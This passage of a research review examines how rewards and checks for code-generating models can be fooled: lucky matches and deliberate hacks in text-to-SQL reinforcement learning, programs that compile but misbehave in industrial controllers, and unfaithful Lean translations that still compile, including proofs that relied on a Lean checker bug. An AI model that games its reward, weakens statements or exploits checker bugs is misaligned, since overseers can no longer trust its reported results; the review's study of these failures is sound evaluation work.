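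These totals matter less than they seem to, because GRPO compares queries only within a group. The table uses the same mix as the last section's group of eight, in which two queries fail to run, five run but are wrong, and one is right. It counts only the reward terms for running and matching. The last column replaces the right query with another wrong one that runs.

| Reward | Runs but wrong | Matches | Advantage of a wrong query that runs | The same, when none match |
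|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReEx-SQL | 3 | 6 | +0.21 | +0.58 |
| Reasoning-SQL | 1 | 4 | −0.11 | +0.58 |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.28 | +0.58 |
| Match alone | 0 | 1 | −0.38 | 0 |

If one query matches, a small reward for running does little harm. If none match, a reward of 0.1 has the same effect as a reward of 3, as with the partial credit for compiling. On questions the model cannot yet answer, Yao and colleagues' reward therefore trains it to write anything that runs.

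### How much the reward for running adds

Pourreza and colleagues tested the running term by training a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for matching, then training it again with the running term added. They evaluated both versions on the 1,534 questions of BIRD's development set. With the running term, the share of queries that ran rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, or 21 more queries, but the share that matched rose only from 62.3% to 62.8%, or 8 more. When the researchers gave the model exactly the tables it needed, the gain shrank to one question.

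The matching reward already favored queries that run, since a query that fails to run cannot match. On its own, it raised the share of running queries from 93.0% to 95.0%. The other partial rewards together added 18 more right answers.

The term for running seems to matter more in *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). During training, the model may revise a query up to three times. It earns 0.5 if its first and last queries both run and 0.25 if only the last one does, and it loses 0.25 if it turns a running query into a broken one. A match on the first try earns 2. Removing the running term lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on BIRD, 0.6 on the older Spider benchmark, and 2.8 on a stricter version of Spider that checks each query on several databases. I expect such a term to help most where the model has to repair its own queries, but the drops are small enough that a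 repeat run might change them.

Dai and colleagues removed the running and matching terms together, which cut accuracy from 60.9% to 54.4%. That experiment can't separate the two.

### Partial credit when matches are rare

The argument for partial credit is that a match is all or nothing, so a model rewarded only for matching learns nothing from a group of queries in which none match. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a group of six queries, the number Pourreza and colleagues drew per question, would contain no match 74% of the time. With the sixteen that Yao and colleagues drew, the figure falls to 44%.

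Partial credit can depend on what a query returns rather than on whether it runs. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues, 2025) compares the query's result with the reference result and averages three scores: the share of returned columns that belong there, the share of required columns that are present, and how close the number of rows is. In the paper's example, a query that returns an unwanted surname column and omits a filter scores 0.5, 1 and 0.4, an average of 0.63. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 50.0% on BIRD, up from 38.2% before training.

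Model size seems to matter too. In *Think2SQL*, a later paper on newer models, Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report that small models need this denser feedback, while large ones do well with rare, all-or-nothing rewards. This is consistent with stronger models writing more matching queries and so earning those rewards more often.

But a badly or subtly wrong query can return a nearly right result. If ten drivers meet the condition and the whole-number division drops one, the query scores 1, 1 and 0.9. That is almost as much as the correct query earns, even though the mistake may affect the main thing the question asks about.

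Yao and colleagues tried finer-grained rewards and found that these made models "lazy", so that they settled for easy partial credit. They give no figures for this, but they compare their simple reward with Pourreza and colleagues' weighted sum, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model in both cases. The model trained with the simple reward scored 66.5% on BIRD, against 64.2% with the weighted sum, and 87.2% on Spider, against 81.4%.

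This is weaker evidence than it looks. In Pourreza and colleagues' paper, 64.2% is the score of an untrained model that had examples of the trained model's reasoning in its prompt. The trained model scored 65.3%. The Spider scores already differed widely before training, when Yao and colleagues measured 86.6% and Pourreza and colleagues measured 79.4%. Training therefore added 0.6 points on Spider with the simple reward and 2.0 with the weighted sum. On BIRD, the simple reward had the larger gain, 5.0 points compared with 2.2. The teams also cleaned their training data differently, so the comparison doesn't settle which reward is better.

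### Ten customers and ten orders

All of these designs treat a match as proof that the query is right. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, show how it can fail. They asked a model how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, and its query counted distinct orders. Reduced to one table, the two versions look like this:

```sql
-- reference
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM grocery_orders_2025;

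-- the model's query
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT order_id) FROM grocery_orders_2025;
```

In the database available to the model, each of the ten buyers had placed one order, so both queries returned 10 and the model's incorrect query earned the full reward. On an altered copy, where two buyers had placed five orders between them, the reference query returned 12 and the model's returned 15.

This is a false accept, and it is more likely when a question concerns a small part of the data, such as one city or one year. Rai and colleagues made realistic buggy versions of reference queries for an artificial shop. The share of buggy queries that matched the reference fell from 29.2% with 50 customers in the database to 0.8% with 500.

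The comparison can also be too lenient. BIRD's standard check ignores repeated rows, so a result that lists Ann twice matches one that lists her once. All 203 of the buggy queries that lacked a necessary `DISTINCT` therefore passed.

Evaluators have long been able to catch lucky matches with a SQL test suite, a set of databases with the same tables but different rows. A query has to match on all of them. Rai and colleagues applied Spider's test suite to eight published systems. Between 8.1% and 14.9% of the queries that had matched on the original database failed on another one. These figures are upper limits on the rate of lucky matches, because some failures come from ties or ambiguous references.

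Using a test suite can change whether a training method appears to help. Dai and colleagues' main idea was to let the model consult the database while it reasons. On Spider's development set, this raised accuracy by 2.7 points on the original databases but did not raise it on the test suite. On two harder variants of Spider, however, it raised test-suite accuracy by more than 3 points, so the method probably does help.

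### Hidden copies as part of the reward

Rai and colleagues moved this kind of check into training. The model can explore the original database, D₀, but never sees the altered copies, D₁ to D_K. Let C_k be 1 if the model's query and the reference return the same rows on database D_k, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are then

- ordinary: C₀
- strict: C₀ × C₁ × … × C_K
- mean: C₀ × (C₁ + … + C_K) / K

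If there are two copies, a query that matches on the original and on only one copy gets 1 under the ordinary reward, 0 under the strict reward and 0.5 under the mean reward.

A program makes each copy by applying one edit to the rows that the question concerns. Some edits change the right answer, for example by adding new customers, and so catch a query that always returns 10. Others don't change the right answer but expose a particular bug. Adding an order from an existing customer catches a query that counts orders instead of customers. Splitting a payment into two instalments catches a query that joins orders to payments and counts the same order twice. Other copies contain cancelled orders, or outdated records that the query should ignore.

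### What the copies caught

Before training, Rai and colleagues tested the strict reward on 1,302 questions, using 1,814 buggy queries, 2,847 correct ones and 2,839 deliberate hacks. The hacks returned the answer as a constant, returned nothing, or picked out rows by their ID numbers. For each question, they chose one query of each kind at random.

The share of buggy queries that earned the full reward fell from 29.5% to 16.8%, and the share of hacks from 54.1% to 1.9%. None of the 2,847 correct queries lost its reward. The table breaks down the share for buggy queries by type.

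| Bug | Original database | With two hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a necessary `DISTINCT` | 28.6% | 7.4% |
| Counts orders instead of customers | 24.6% | 10.4% |
| Counts rows twice after a join | 30.3% | 20.2% |
| Includes orders with the wrong status | 39.7% | 25.6% |
| Leaves out refunds | 54.5% | 37.7% |
| Ignores invoice corrections | 69.3% | 36.0% |
| Includes customers without orders | 40.0% | 40.0% |

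More than half of the buggy queries that had been rewarded still were, mostly because the random copy of the database changed nothing that would expose the bugs. Rai and colleagues had committed in advance to a target of halving the share of buggy queries that were rewarded, but it fell by 43%. When they chose copies to expose the known bugs, only 1.5% of buggy queries were rewarded, but nobody knows a model's future bugs that well. Copies from a second program, which was written without reference to the bug types, did about as well as the random ones.

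The perfect record on correct queries may largely reflect how the questions were selected. Rai and colleagues kept a question only if its alternative correct queries agreed with the reference on every database. If the 2,847 queries came from those alternatives, it was almost guaranteed that none would be marked wrong.

A single database with 150 customers, as many as the original and two copies combined, let through fewer accidental matches than the copies did, accepting only 7.8% of the buggy queries. But it accepted every hack that returned a constant or used ID numbers, because the model can read those values from a large database as easily as from a small one.

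Rai and colleagues also scored the buggy queries with partial-credit rewards, which averaged 0.65, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary match. They did not train a model on these rewards, so the figures show how much reward buggy queries receive but not how it would affect a model in training.

### Training with the better check

In the training experiment, Rai and colleagues taught Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, from 353 scripted examples, then trained it with GRPO using either the ordinary reward or the mean reward. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which set the order of the questions and the random draws. For training they used the copies chosen with known bugs in mind.

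An answer to one of the paper's own test questions counted as correct only if it matched on the original database and on all four new copies. Before GRPO training, 9.4% of answers met this standard.

| Seed | Ordinary reward | Mean reward with copies | Difference | Difference on Spider's test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 | +3.3 |
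| All | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 | +1.6 |

The model trained with the better check did worse on the shop questions and slightly better on Spider. Neither difference is reliable, because seed 1 alone gives the opposite result on both. Given the variation between seeds, the true difference could lie anywhere from −13.7 to +7.3 points on the shop questions and from −3.2 to +6.4 on Spider.

Even the gain on Spider comes mostly from the ordinary reward lowering the score. The model scored 29.1% there before GRPO, 29.3% after training with the copies and 27.8% after training with the ordinary reward.

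Rai and colleagues attribute this to the two rewards seldom disagreeing. During training, 84% to 88% of the model's queries matched on the original database, and only 5% to 8% of those matches were lucky, meaning the query failed on a copy. The rewards therefore differed on about one query in sixteen.

When the two rewards differ, the effect can be large. Suppose all six queries in a group match on the original database, but one of them matches only by luck. The ordinary reward gives every query an advantage of zero, while the strict reward gives the lucky one −2.24 and the others +0.45. But such groups were rare. In one run with the mean reward, only 28 of 240 groups gave the model anything to learn from, and with the ordinary reward, 26 would have. Most of the training questions were too easy for either reward to teach the model much.

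The test questions were also a poor match for the training questions. Of the 331 test questions, 214 required the model to ignore outdated records, something no training question covered.

A second experiment used 36 hard questions on which 89% of the model's matches had been lucky, so the two rewards differed constantly. During training, the share of lucky queries rose from 59% to 73% under the ordinary reward and stayed at 53% under the strict one. Withholding reward for wrong queries still didn't help, because the model rarely wrote a correct one. The final score was again slightly higher under the ordinary reward, at 7.1% compared with 6.3%, with one run each.

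Deliberate hacking did not become common either. Rai and colleagues read 48 wrong answers and found no hacks among them. In another test, they planted a table of saved answers in each database and first taught the model to look there some of the time. GRPO reduced these lookups from 17% of answers to about 2% under both rewards. The ordinary reward often gave the lookups credit, but they earned 0.65 on average, compared with 0.88 for other queries, so training favored the other queries. Lookups might earn more than other queries on questions that the model can't solve.

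These results come from one small model and one artificial shop. Cohere's much larger Command A answered 81% of the same test questions correctly without this training. The audit is good evidence that the copies improve the check, but the training runs are too noisy to show whether the copies also improve the model.

### Errors that leave the result unchanged

Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, make a more general argument about what a reward can teach. They define a reward's sensitivity to an error e as

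| E[R | e] − E[R | no e] |

The sensitivity is the difference in average reward between queries that contain the error and queries that don't. Their theorem is that if the sensitivity is zero, both groups receive the same average advantage, so training has no systematic tendency to remove the error.

Their example is a query that counts female students but also joins two tables it doesn't need. It returns the right count, so it earns the full reward. Whether the extra join is an error depends on the data. If each student must have exactly one enrolment, the join can never change the result, and the query is correct in the sense used throughout this report, though slow. If a student can have two enrolments, the query may count her twice, in which case its count was right only by chance. Running it on an altered copy of the database would expose that error.

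The argument holds for an error that never affects the reward on any question, but not for every error with zero sensitivity, because GRPO compares answers to the same question. Suppose two questions come up equally often. On the easy one, queries with the error match 70% of the time and queries without it 90%. On the hard one, the figures are 10% and 30%. If the model makes the error in two thirds of its answers to the easy question and one third of its answers to the hard one, both kinds of query match 50% of the time overall. The sensitivity is zero, but the error lowers the match rate by 20 percentage points on each question, so GRPO would make the error less frequent.

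The evidence in *Reward Blindness* is thin. The paper simulates a policy with two numbers, the probabilities of a join error and of a filter error, instead of training a language model. When join errors never changed the result, their rate stayed at 20% through 2,000 steps, while filter errors almost vanished. That follows from how the simulation was built. The paper also compares error rates in two published systems, neither of which had used reinforcement learning. Across four types of error, those the reward was more sensitive to had larger reductions (a rank correlation of 0.95). When the fifth type, misuse of `GROUP BY`, was included, the correlation disappeared (−0.05). The reward was least sensitive to that type of error, but its rate fell by 98%.

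Rai and colleagues' training runs are a better test. The ordinary reward gives a lucky query the same score as a correct one. In the main experiment with seed 0, lucky queries fell from 10.7% of matches to 5.9%, perhaps because the model became more careful in general, but on the hard questions they became more common. When a reward doesn't distinguish an error from a correct answer, training can make the error more or less common. This conclusion is weaker than the theorem's name suggests, but it is still a reason to measure such errors separately.

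### When the reference query is wrong

A match reward also depends on the reference being right. Suppose the reference for the drivers question used `points / starts > 10`, where whole-number division drops the fraction. On any database with a driver who averages between 10 and 11, the correct query then fails to match, which is a false reject. If seven of a model's eight queries are correct and the eighth repeats the annotator's mistake, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the correct ones get −0.38, so training reinforces the mistake.

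Such mistakes are common. More than half of BIRD's Mini-Dev examples contain errors. For BIRD's training data, estimates depend on how thoroughly people checked. Papicchio and colleagues removed 421 of 9,428 examples as faulty or duplicated. Pourreza and colleagues removed 1,402, or 15%, after two language models both flagged them as incorrect. Errors that only one model flagged stayed in the data.

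Yao and colleagues used a simpler rule, dropping examples whose reference query returned no rows or took more than five seconds. This removed about 1,400 examples from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider. An empty reference result causes false accepts because any query that returns no rows matches it. A model could therefore earn the full reward for a query that returns nothing only because it misspells a name in the filter.

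Cleaning the data may matter more than adjusting the reward. When Yao and colleagues added a set of artificial questions to their training data, accuracy on BIRD fell from 64.9% to 64.6%. They then kept only the questions for which an earlier model had matched the reference at least once in ten attempts, and accuracy rose to 66.5%. This 1.9-point gain is more than three times what Pourreza and colleagues got from rewarding queries for running. However, the filter also discards sound questions that are too hard for the earlier model.

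Wrong reference queries distort evaluation as well as training. BIRD's development set has the same kind of errors, so part of a small gain on it could come from learning the annotators' habits.

Hidden copies make this problem worse. On a database where no driver averages between 10 and 11, the correct query matches the faulty reference by luck and earns its reward. Each altered copy is another chance for the two to differ, and under the strict reward the correct query gets nothing if they differ on even one. Rai and colleagues avoided this by writing every reference a second time in pandas, a Python library for handling tables, and keeping a question only if both versions agreed on every database. Doing the same for BIRD would mean writing a second reference for more than nine thousand questions.

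## How far compile rates overstate success: industrial control programs and Lean statements

Execution match compares only the one result that a SQL query returns, but a program that controls a machine sets its outputs repeatedly, and any of them can be wrong. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models write such programs and checked the outputs at every step. About 84% of the attempts compiled, but only 72% behaved correctly.

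### Programs that run in cycles

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that repeats a cycle called a scan. In each scan it reads its inputs, such as buttons and sensors, runs its program once, and updates its outputs, such as motors and lamps. Engineers often write these programs in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal. The program can store values between scans, so an output may depend on events many scans earlier.

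Chen and colleagues collected 301 programs, mostly from public code repositories, and wrote a description of each with help from language models. Two control engineers checked the descriptions against the programs. A model receives the description and the names and types of the inputs and outputs, and has to write the program without seeing the original. The evaluator then feeds the same inputs to both programs and compares all their outputs after every scan, and the model fails the task if any output differs.

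Eight models attempted every task with a direct prompt and with adapted versions of three published systems that also use compiler errors to repair the code. Of the 9,632 attempts, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% were correct, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The table shows how the gap under the direct prompt grew with the length of the original program.

| Lines in the original | Compiles | Correct | Gap in points | Correct among those that compile |
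|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90.83% | 87.17% | 3.67 | 96% |
| 21–40 | 88.62% | 80.43% | 8.19 | 91% |
| 41–80 | 72.92% | 54.63% | 18.29 | 75% |
| More than 80 | 72.69% | 48.61% | 24.07 | 67% |

The compile rate is almost the same in the last two rows, but correctness drops by six points. The last row has only 27 tasks, so that drop is uncertain, but the trend over the whole table is clear.

The compile rate was still a good guide for comparing models. With the direct prompt, it ranged from 69% for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 97% for GPT-5.5 and ranked the eight models almost exactly as correctness did. For every model, between 85% and 91% of the programs that compiled were correct.

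The compile rate was a poor guide for comparing methods. An adapted version of LLM4PLC, which repairs code until it compiles, raised the compile rate from 84.9% to 90.5%, but correctness fell from 74.6% to 74.4%. The original LLM4PLC also checks programs against formal properties, a step that Chen and colleagues left out, so this result doesn't apply to the full system.

### A wrong output that a reset hides

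One task asks for a shift register, a row of four bits, Q0 to Q3. On a signal, each bit moves one place along and a new bit, D0, enters at the front. The original program starts at the far end so that it copies each old value before overwriting it. GPT-4o's program starts at the front:

```
(* original *)
Q3 := Q2;  Q2 := Q1;  Q1 := Q0;  Q0 := D0;

(* GPT-4o's order *)
Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;
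```

In GPT-4o's version, the first assignment destroys the old Q0, and the other three copy the new value down the row. The compiler has no reason to object, because both versions contain the same four legal assignments. The test reveals the error for only two scans:

| Scan | Command | Original | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set all bits to 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
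| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

Anyone who compared only the final outputs would have called the program correct, but a valve held open by Q3 would have closed two scans too early.

Such temporary errors are common. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs, written by five models, that compiled and ran but gave a wrong output at some point. Comparing only the last scan of each test would have missed 98 of them and raised the five models' apparent share of correct programs from 79.5% to 86.1%. Comparing every fifth scan, along with the first and last, would have missed 34, and comparing every second scan would have missed 11.

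About two thirds of the 157 errors fall into three groups: 43 programs updated their outputs wrongly, 35 had faulty arithmetic or boundary conditions, and 25 had errors in timing or call order. One program calls a timer before giving it the current sensor reading, so a light comes on one scan late. Only three failures were mere differences in numerical precision.

Even the 72% figure may be too high. Half of the tasks had tests of 15 scans or fewer, and a program can pass a short test but still fail on an input sequence the test left out.

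### What repair and self-written tests added

Chen and colleagues also built CycleGen, a method to narrow the gap. The model first writes up to six short tests from the description, predicting the outputs for each scan. In a separate context, it then writes five programs without access to the tests. If a program fails to compile, the model gets one attempt to repair it using the compiler's messages. CycleGen runs the tests on all the programs that compile and returns the one that does best. The table shows the results with and without each part, averaged over the eight models.

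| Method | Compiles | Correct | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 84.93% | 74.63% | 1,929 |
| Five programs, return the first that compiles | 92.23% | 79.94% | 9,740 |
| The same, with repair | 94.85% | 81.69% | 11,922 |
| Five programs, choose by self-written tests | 92.23% | 81.02% | 16,015 |
| Repair and self-written tests | 94.89% | 83.31% | 18,197 |

The largest gain, 5.3 points, came from simple rejection sampling with the compiler. Roughly 73% of the programs that compiled only after resampling were correct, compared with 88% of those that compiled the first time, probably because compile errors are more common on hard tasks. The method always generated five programs, so stopping at the first one that compiled would use far fewer tokens.

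Compiler-guided repair added 2.28 points when the self-written tests were used to choose the program. Choosing by those tests added 1.62 points when the programs had already gone through repair, turning 49 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures.

One reason the tests helped so little is that the same model writes both the programs and the tests, and it may misread the description both times. Chen and colleagues ran the tests for a sample of 24 tasks on the original programs, and 63 of the 138 usable sets of tests falsely rejected the original program in at least one case. Better tests could have added only a little more, because in 327 of the 402 attempts that still failed, none of the five programs to choose from was known to be correct.

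CycleGen raised the number of correct programs but did not narrow the gap between the compile rate and correctness, which was 11.6 points with both repair and tests, compared with 10.3 for a single program. Chen and colleagues developed CycleGen on the same benchmark they used to measure it, so the gains could be smaller on new tasks.

Huang, Liu and Chi (2026), in *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem when they repaired decompiled code for the Unix command `cut`. The code compiled and passed quick checks but only 2 of 5 official tests. After two rounds of repair guided by those tests, it passed all five.

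### Why Lean can certify a statement nobody asked for

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel verifies that the proof establishes the statement. This is a much stronger check than TypeScript's compiler performs. If a person supplies the statement and a model supplies the proof, the kernel tests whether the model's output is correct, because the statement defines the task.

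The situation changes when the model also writes the statement. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, give an example based on a familiar inequality: for any two numbers a and b that are not negative, √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2. Here are two Lean statements, without their proofs:

```lean
-- the intended theorem
theorem am_gm (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
  Real.sqrt (a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2

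-- a weaker theorem
theorem am_gm_weak (a b : ℝ) (ha : 1 ≤ a) (hb : 1 ≤ b) :
  Real.sqrt (a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2
```

Both statements are true, and Lean will accept a proof of either. But the weaker one covers only numbers of at least 1, so a proof of it does not establish the inequality for a = 0.5.

Researchers who study translation into Lean often ask the model to translate only the statement, not its proof. The model writes `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning as long as the statement is well formed, so even a false statement can pass. In this use Lean is a validity oracle, and a translation is correct, or *faithful*, if it means the same as the original.

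### Five ways to compile without the theorem

Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes a system that translates theorems from research papers into Lean and then searches for earlier versions of them. At first, Porto counted a translation as successful if the file compiled. Five kinds of failure got through, one after another, as Porto tightened the rules:

1. **An empty file.** In the first run, all five translations were empty files, which compile without errors. Porto then required at least one substantial declaration.
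2. **A placeholder definition.** One file contained `def CongruentNumber := True`. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all rational, and this definition mentions no number or triangle. Porto changed the prompt to discourage such definitions.
3. **A correct definition without the theorem.** For the same paper, the model then defined congruent numbers properly but left out the theorem about them.
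4. **A `sorry` inside a definition.** The definition had a name and a type, but `sorry` stood where its content should have been.
5. **Half of an equivalence.** The paper's theorem had the form "A if and only if B", but the translation covered only one direction.

A program can look for empty files or misplaced uses of `sorry` without knowing the original theorem, but it needs the original to detect that a translation has dropped one direction of an "if and only if", because "if A then B" is a correct translation when the paper claims only that. Porto concludes that no check of the Lean text alone can establish that a translation is faithful.

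Porto then read seven translations that had compiled and judged four of them faithful. Seven is too few to estimate a general rate, especially since Porto had chosen the translating model for its performance on some of the same papers.

### Measuring the gap on textbook statements

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a larger scale, using 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored its meaning at least 9 out of 10. They did not compare translations with a single reference because a statement can have many faithful translations.

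To test these judges, three people scored 59 translations by Aristotle, a separate Lean system, without seeing the judges' grades. The judges' verdict matched the majority of the reviewers in 54 cases (91.5%). The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances, but only 4 of the 7 rejections of translations that compiled. The reviewers also disagreed with each other about meaning, with pairs giving the same verdict in 76% to 91% of cases.

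The table gives the results for eight systems. The first two are general-purpose models that received a single prompt, and the next five are specialised in Lean. The eighth is an agent that uses GPT-5.2 with access to messages from Lean, a search for existing definitions, and draft translations from Herald. The table's final column estimates how much of each gap comes from real translation errors.

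| System | Compiles | Accepted | Gap in points | Real errors in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 |
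| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |

For the agent, the last column comes from human reviewers. They examined all 67 rejected translations that compiled and found 54 of them wrong. For the other systems, Claude Opus 5.5 classified each rejection with the help of Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification. In a trial on rejections that people had already labelled, this procedure found 47 of the 57 errors.

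A small gap can mean that a system seldom produces valid Lean. Kimina-Prover's gap is 6.5 points, but 14 of its 24 valid translations were wrong. The agent has the largest gap but also more than twice as many accepted translations as any other system in the table.

Some of the agent's errors are easy to miss. One textbook statement requires a function to turn every loop into a loop that can shrink to a point. The agent wrote that for every loop, some loop exists that can shrink to a point. This is like replacing "every student passed" with "for every student, somebody passed". The new condition is always true, because a loop that never moves satisfies it.

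In another case, the original says that a nonempty set of square matrices must contain the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, gives them the zero matrix as their "inverse". The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions in the agent's translation but does not contain the identity. The textbook rules this out by assuming that the matrices are invertible. Gemini gave the translation 10 points and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

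### What Lean's error messages added

Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with all eight combinations of its three tools to find out which ones helped. Lean's messages had by far the largest effect, raising the compile rate by an average of 49.3 points and the share of accepted translations by 27.2 points. The other 22.1 points, or 45% of the gain in compile rate, were translations that compiled but failed the test of meaning.

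Giving GPT-5.2 Lean's messages, with no other addition, raised valid translations from 54 to 203 and accepted translations from 45 to 127. The share of valid translations that the judges accepted fell from 83% to 63%. Compiler feedback caused no such drop when Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 translate C into Rust. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than GPT-5.2, so the difference may be due to the model as much as the task.

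The rule for ending a run probably contributed to the losses. The prompt required the agent to check the meaning of its translation before finishing, but the run ended as soon as Lean accepted a statement, even if the agent had not checked it. A translation that had lost a condition during repair could therefore become the final answer.

For an agent that already received Lean's messages, searching for definitions lowered the compile rate by 5.1 points but narrowed the gap between that rate and the share of accepted translations by 8.1 points. The share of accepted translations rose by 3.1 points, which could be chance. Looking up what a Mathlib name means may help the agent avoid statements that are valid but wrong.

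Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared feedback from the compiler with feedback about meaning. They had a model translate 300 competition problems, nearly all of which ask for an answer, such as the smallest number with some property. In one condition, the model also received a written solution. Another model judged whether the translations were faithful.

| Feedback | No solution: compiles / also faithful | With solution: compiles / also faithful |
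|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% / 29.7% | 68.0% / 52.7% |
| Lean's messages | 95.7% / 42.7% | 95.0% / 75.0% |
| Lean's messages and criticism of meaning | 94.7% / 50.3% | 96.0% / 77.3% |

When the model had no solution to work from, Lean's messages raised the compile rate by 33.7 percentage points but the rate of faithful translations by only 13.0. When it had a solution, they raised the two rates by 27.0 and 22.3 points. Compiler feedback therefore improved faithfulness much more when the model already had the answer that the theorem should contain.

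The judge may account for part of the shortfall. When SAGE isn't given a solution, it states that a number with the required property exists but doesn't specify its value. Hirtz and colleagues found that the judge often preferred translations that named a number. Systems without SAGE's separate steps frequently guessed a number, and many of the guesses were wrong.

### When most of the gap is the judge's error

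Zhang and colleagues later tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with a single prompt and no tools. The models' statements compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not available for these runs, so GPT-5.2 was the only judge. It accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model, compared with 20.7% of its own single-prompt translations.

This leaves gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points, about the same as the 12 points for control programs. But the control programs had produced wrong outputs, whereas most of the rejected Lean translations seem to have been fine. The review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors. It attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to faulty textbook statements, and 7 to a mixture of the two. If these labels are right, translation errors account for only 0.4 points of the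 gap for GPT-6 Astra and 1.3 points for Opus 5.5.

One textbook statement, for example, puts a condition on the wrong one of two spaces. Both models translated the error literally and in nearly the same way. GPT-5.2 gave Opus 5.5's translation 10 points but GPT-6 Astra's 4, objecting that the theorem needs the condition on the other space. That is a fair criticism of the textbook, but the models' task was to translate the statement.

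The judge did not have to get worse for this to happen. Let e be the share of valid translations that are wrong, τ the share of faithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − f) / (e(1 − f) + (1 − e)(1 − τ))

Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on both wrong and faithful translations, so that τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 of those and 70 of the 700 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of those and 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are real errors. A judge that works well for weak systems can therefore produce a gap for strong ones that comes almost entirely from its own mistakes.

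Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations, and in a trial the review procedure had missed about one in six errors. But some of the evidence does not depend on the reviewers. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected a nearly identical one from the other model. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of those cases.

Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the number of errors among them is unknown. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen the statements in training. The results show that the measured gap is too large for these models, but not how often the models are right.

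A newer judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mickus and Petkevičius cite an evaluation in which 17.9% of the translations that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weakened statements. GPT-6 Sol approved none of these, but it recognised only 52.4% of the statements that had a proper translation.

### Fixing the statement in advance

One way to avoid judging a translation after the fact is to agree on the Lean statement before anyone looks for a proof. Porto describes a prominent example from July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. Alpöge had found the counterexample with the help of a language model. Within hours, others verified it in Lean and in another proof language, Isabelle. They checked it against a statement of the conjecture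 that was already public, so the verification could not have succeeded by changing the question.

When people write statements as they go, a label such as "proved" can overstate what has been proved. Mickus and Petkevičius examined a collaborative project on faster methods for multiplying whole numbers. The project's website listed five of its ten goals as proved, but only three of those proofs established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers.

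A statement fixed in advance can still be wrong. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. Many may be harmless or repeat the same fault in several versions of a benchmark, but Lean itself could confirm a defect in 398 cases.

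Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. Other statements have contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can prove such a theorem without doing the intended mathematics. Still others are false, and a model loses points for failing to prove them even though no proof exists.

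The software around the kernel can also have gaps. In Lean versions before 4.20, a bug let one command report success when the kernel had not checked a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. A model trained on a checker's verdicts can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, as with the web apps that satisfied a lenient build tool. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that evaluators use a corrected version of Lean and inspect which axioms each proof relies on.
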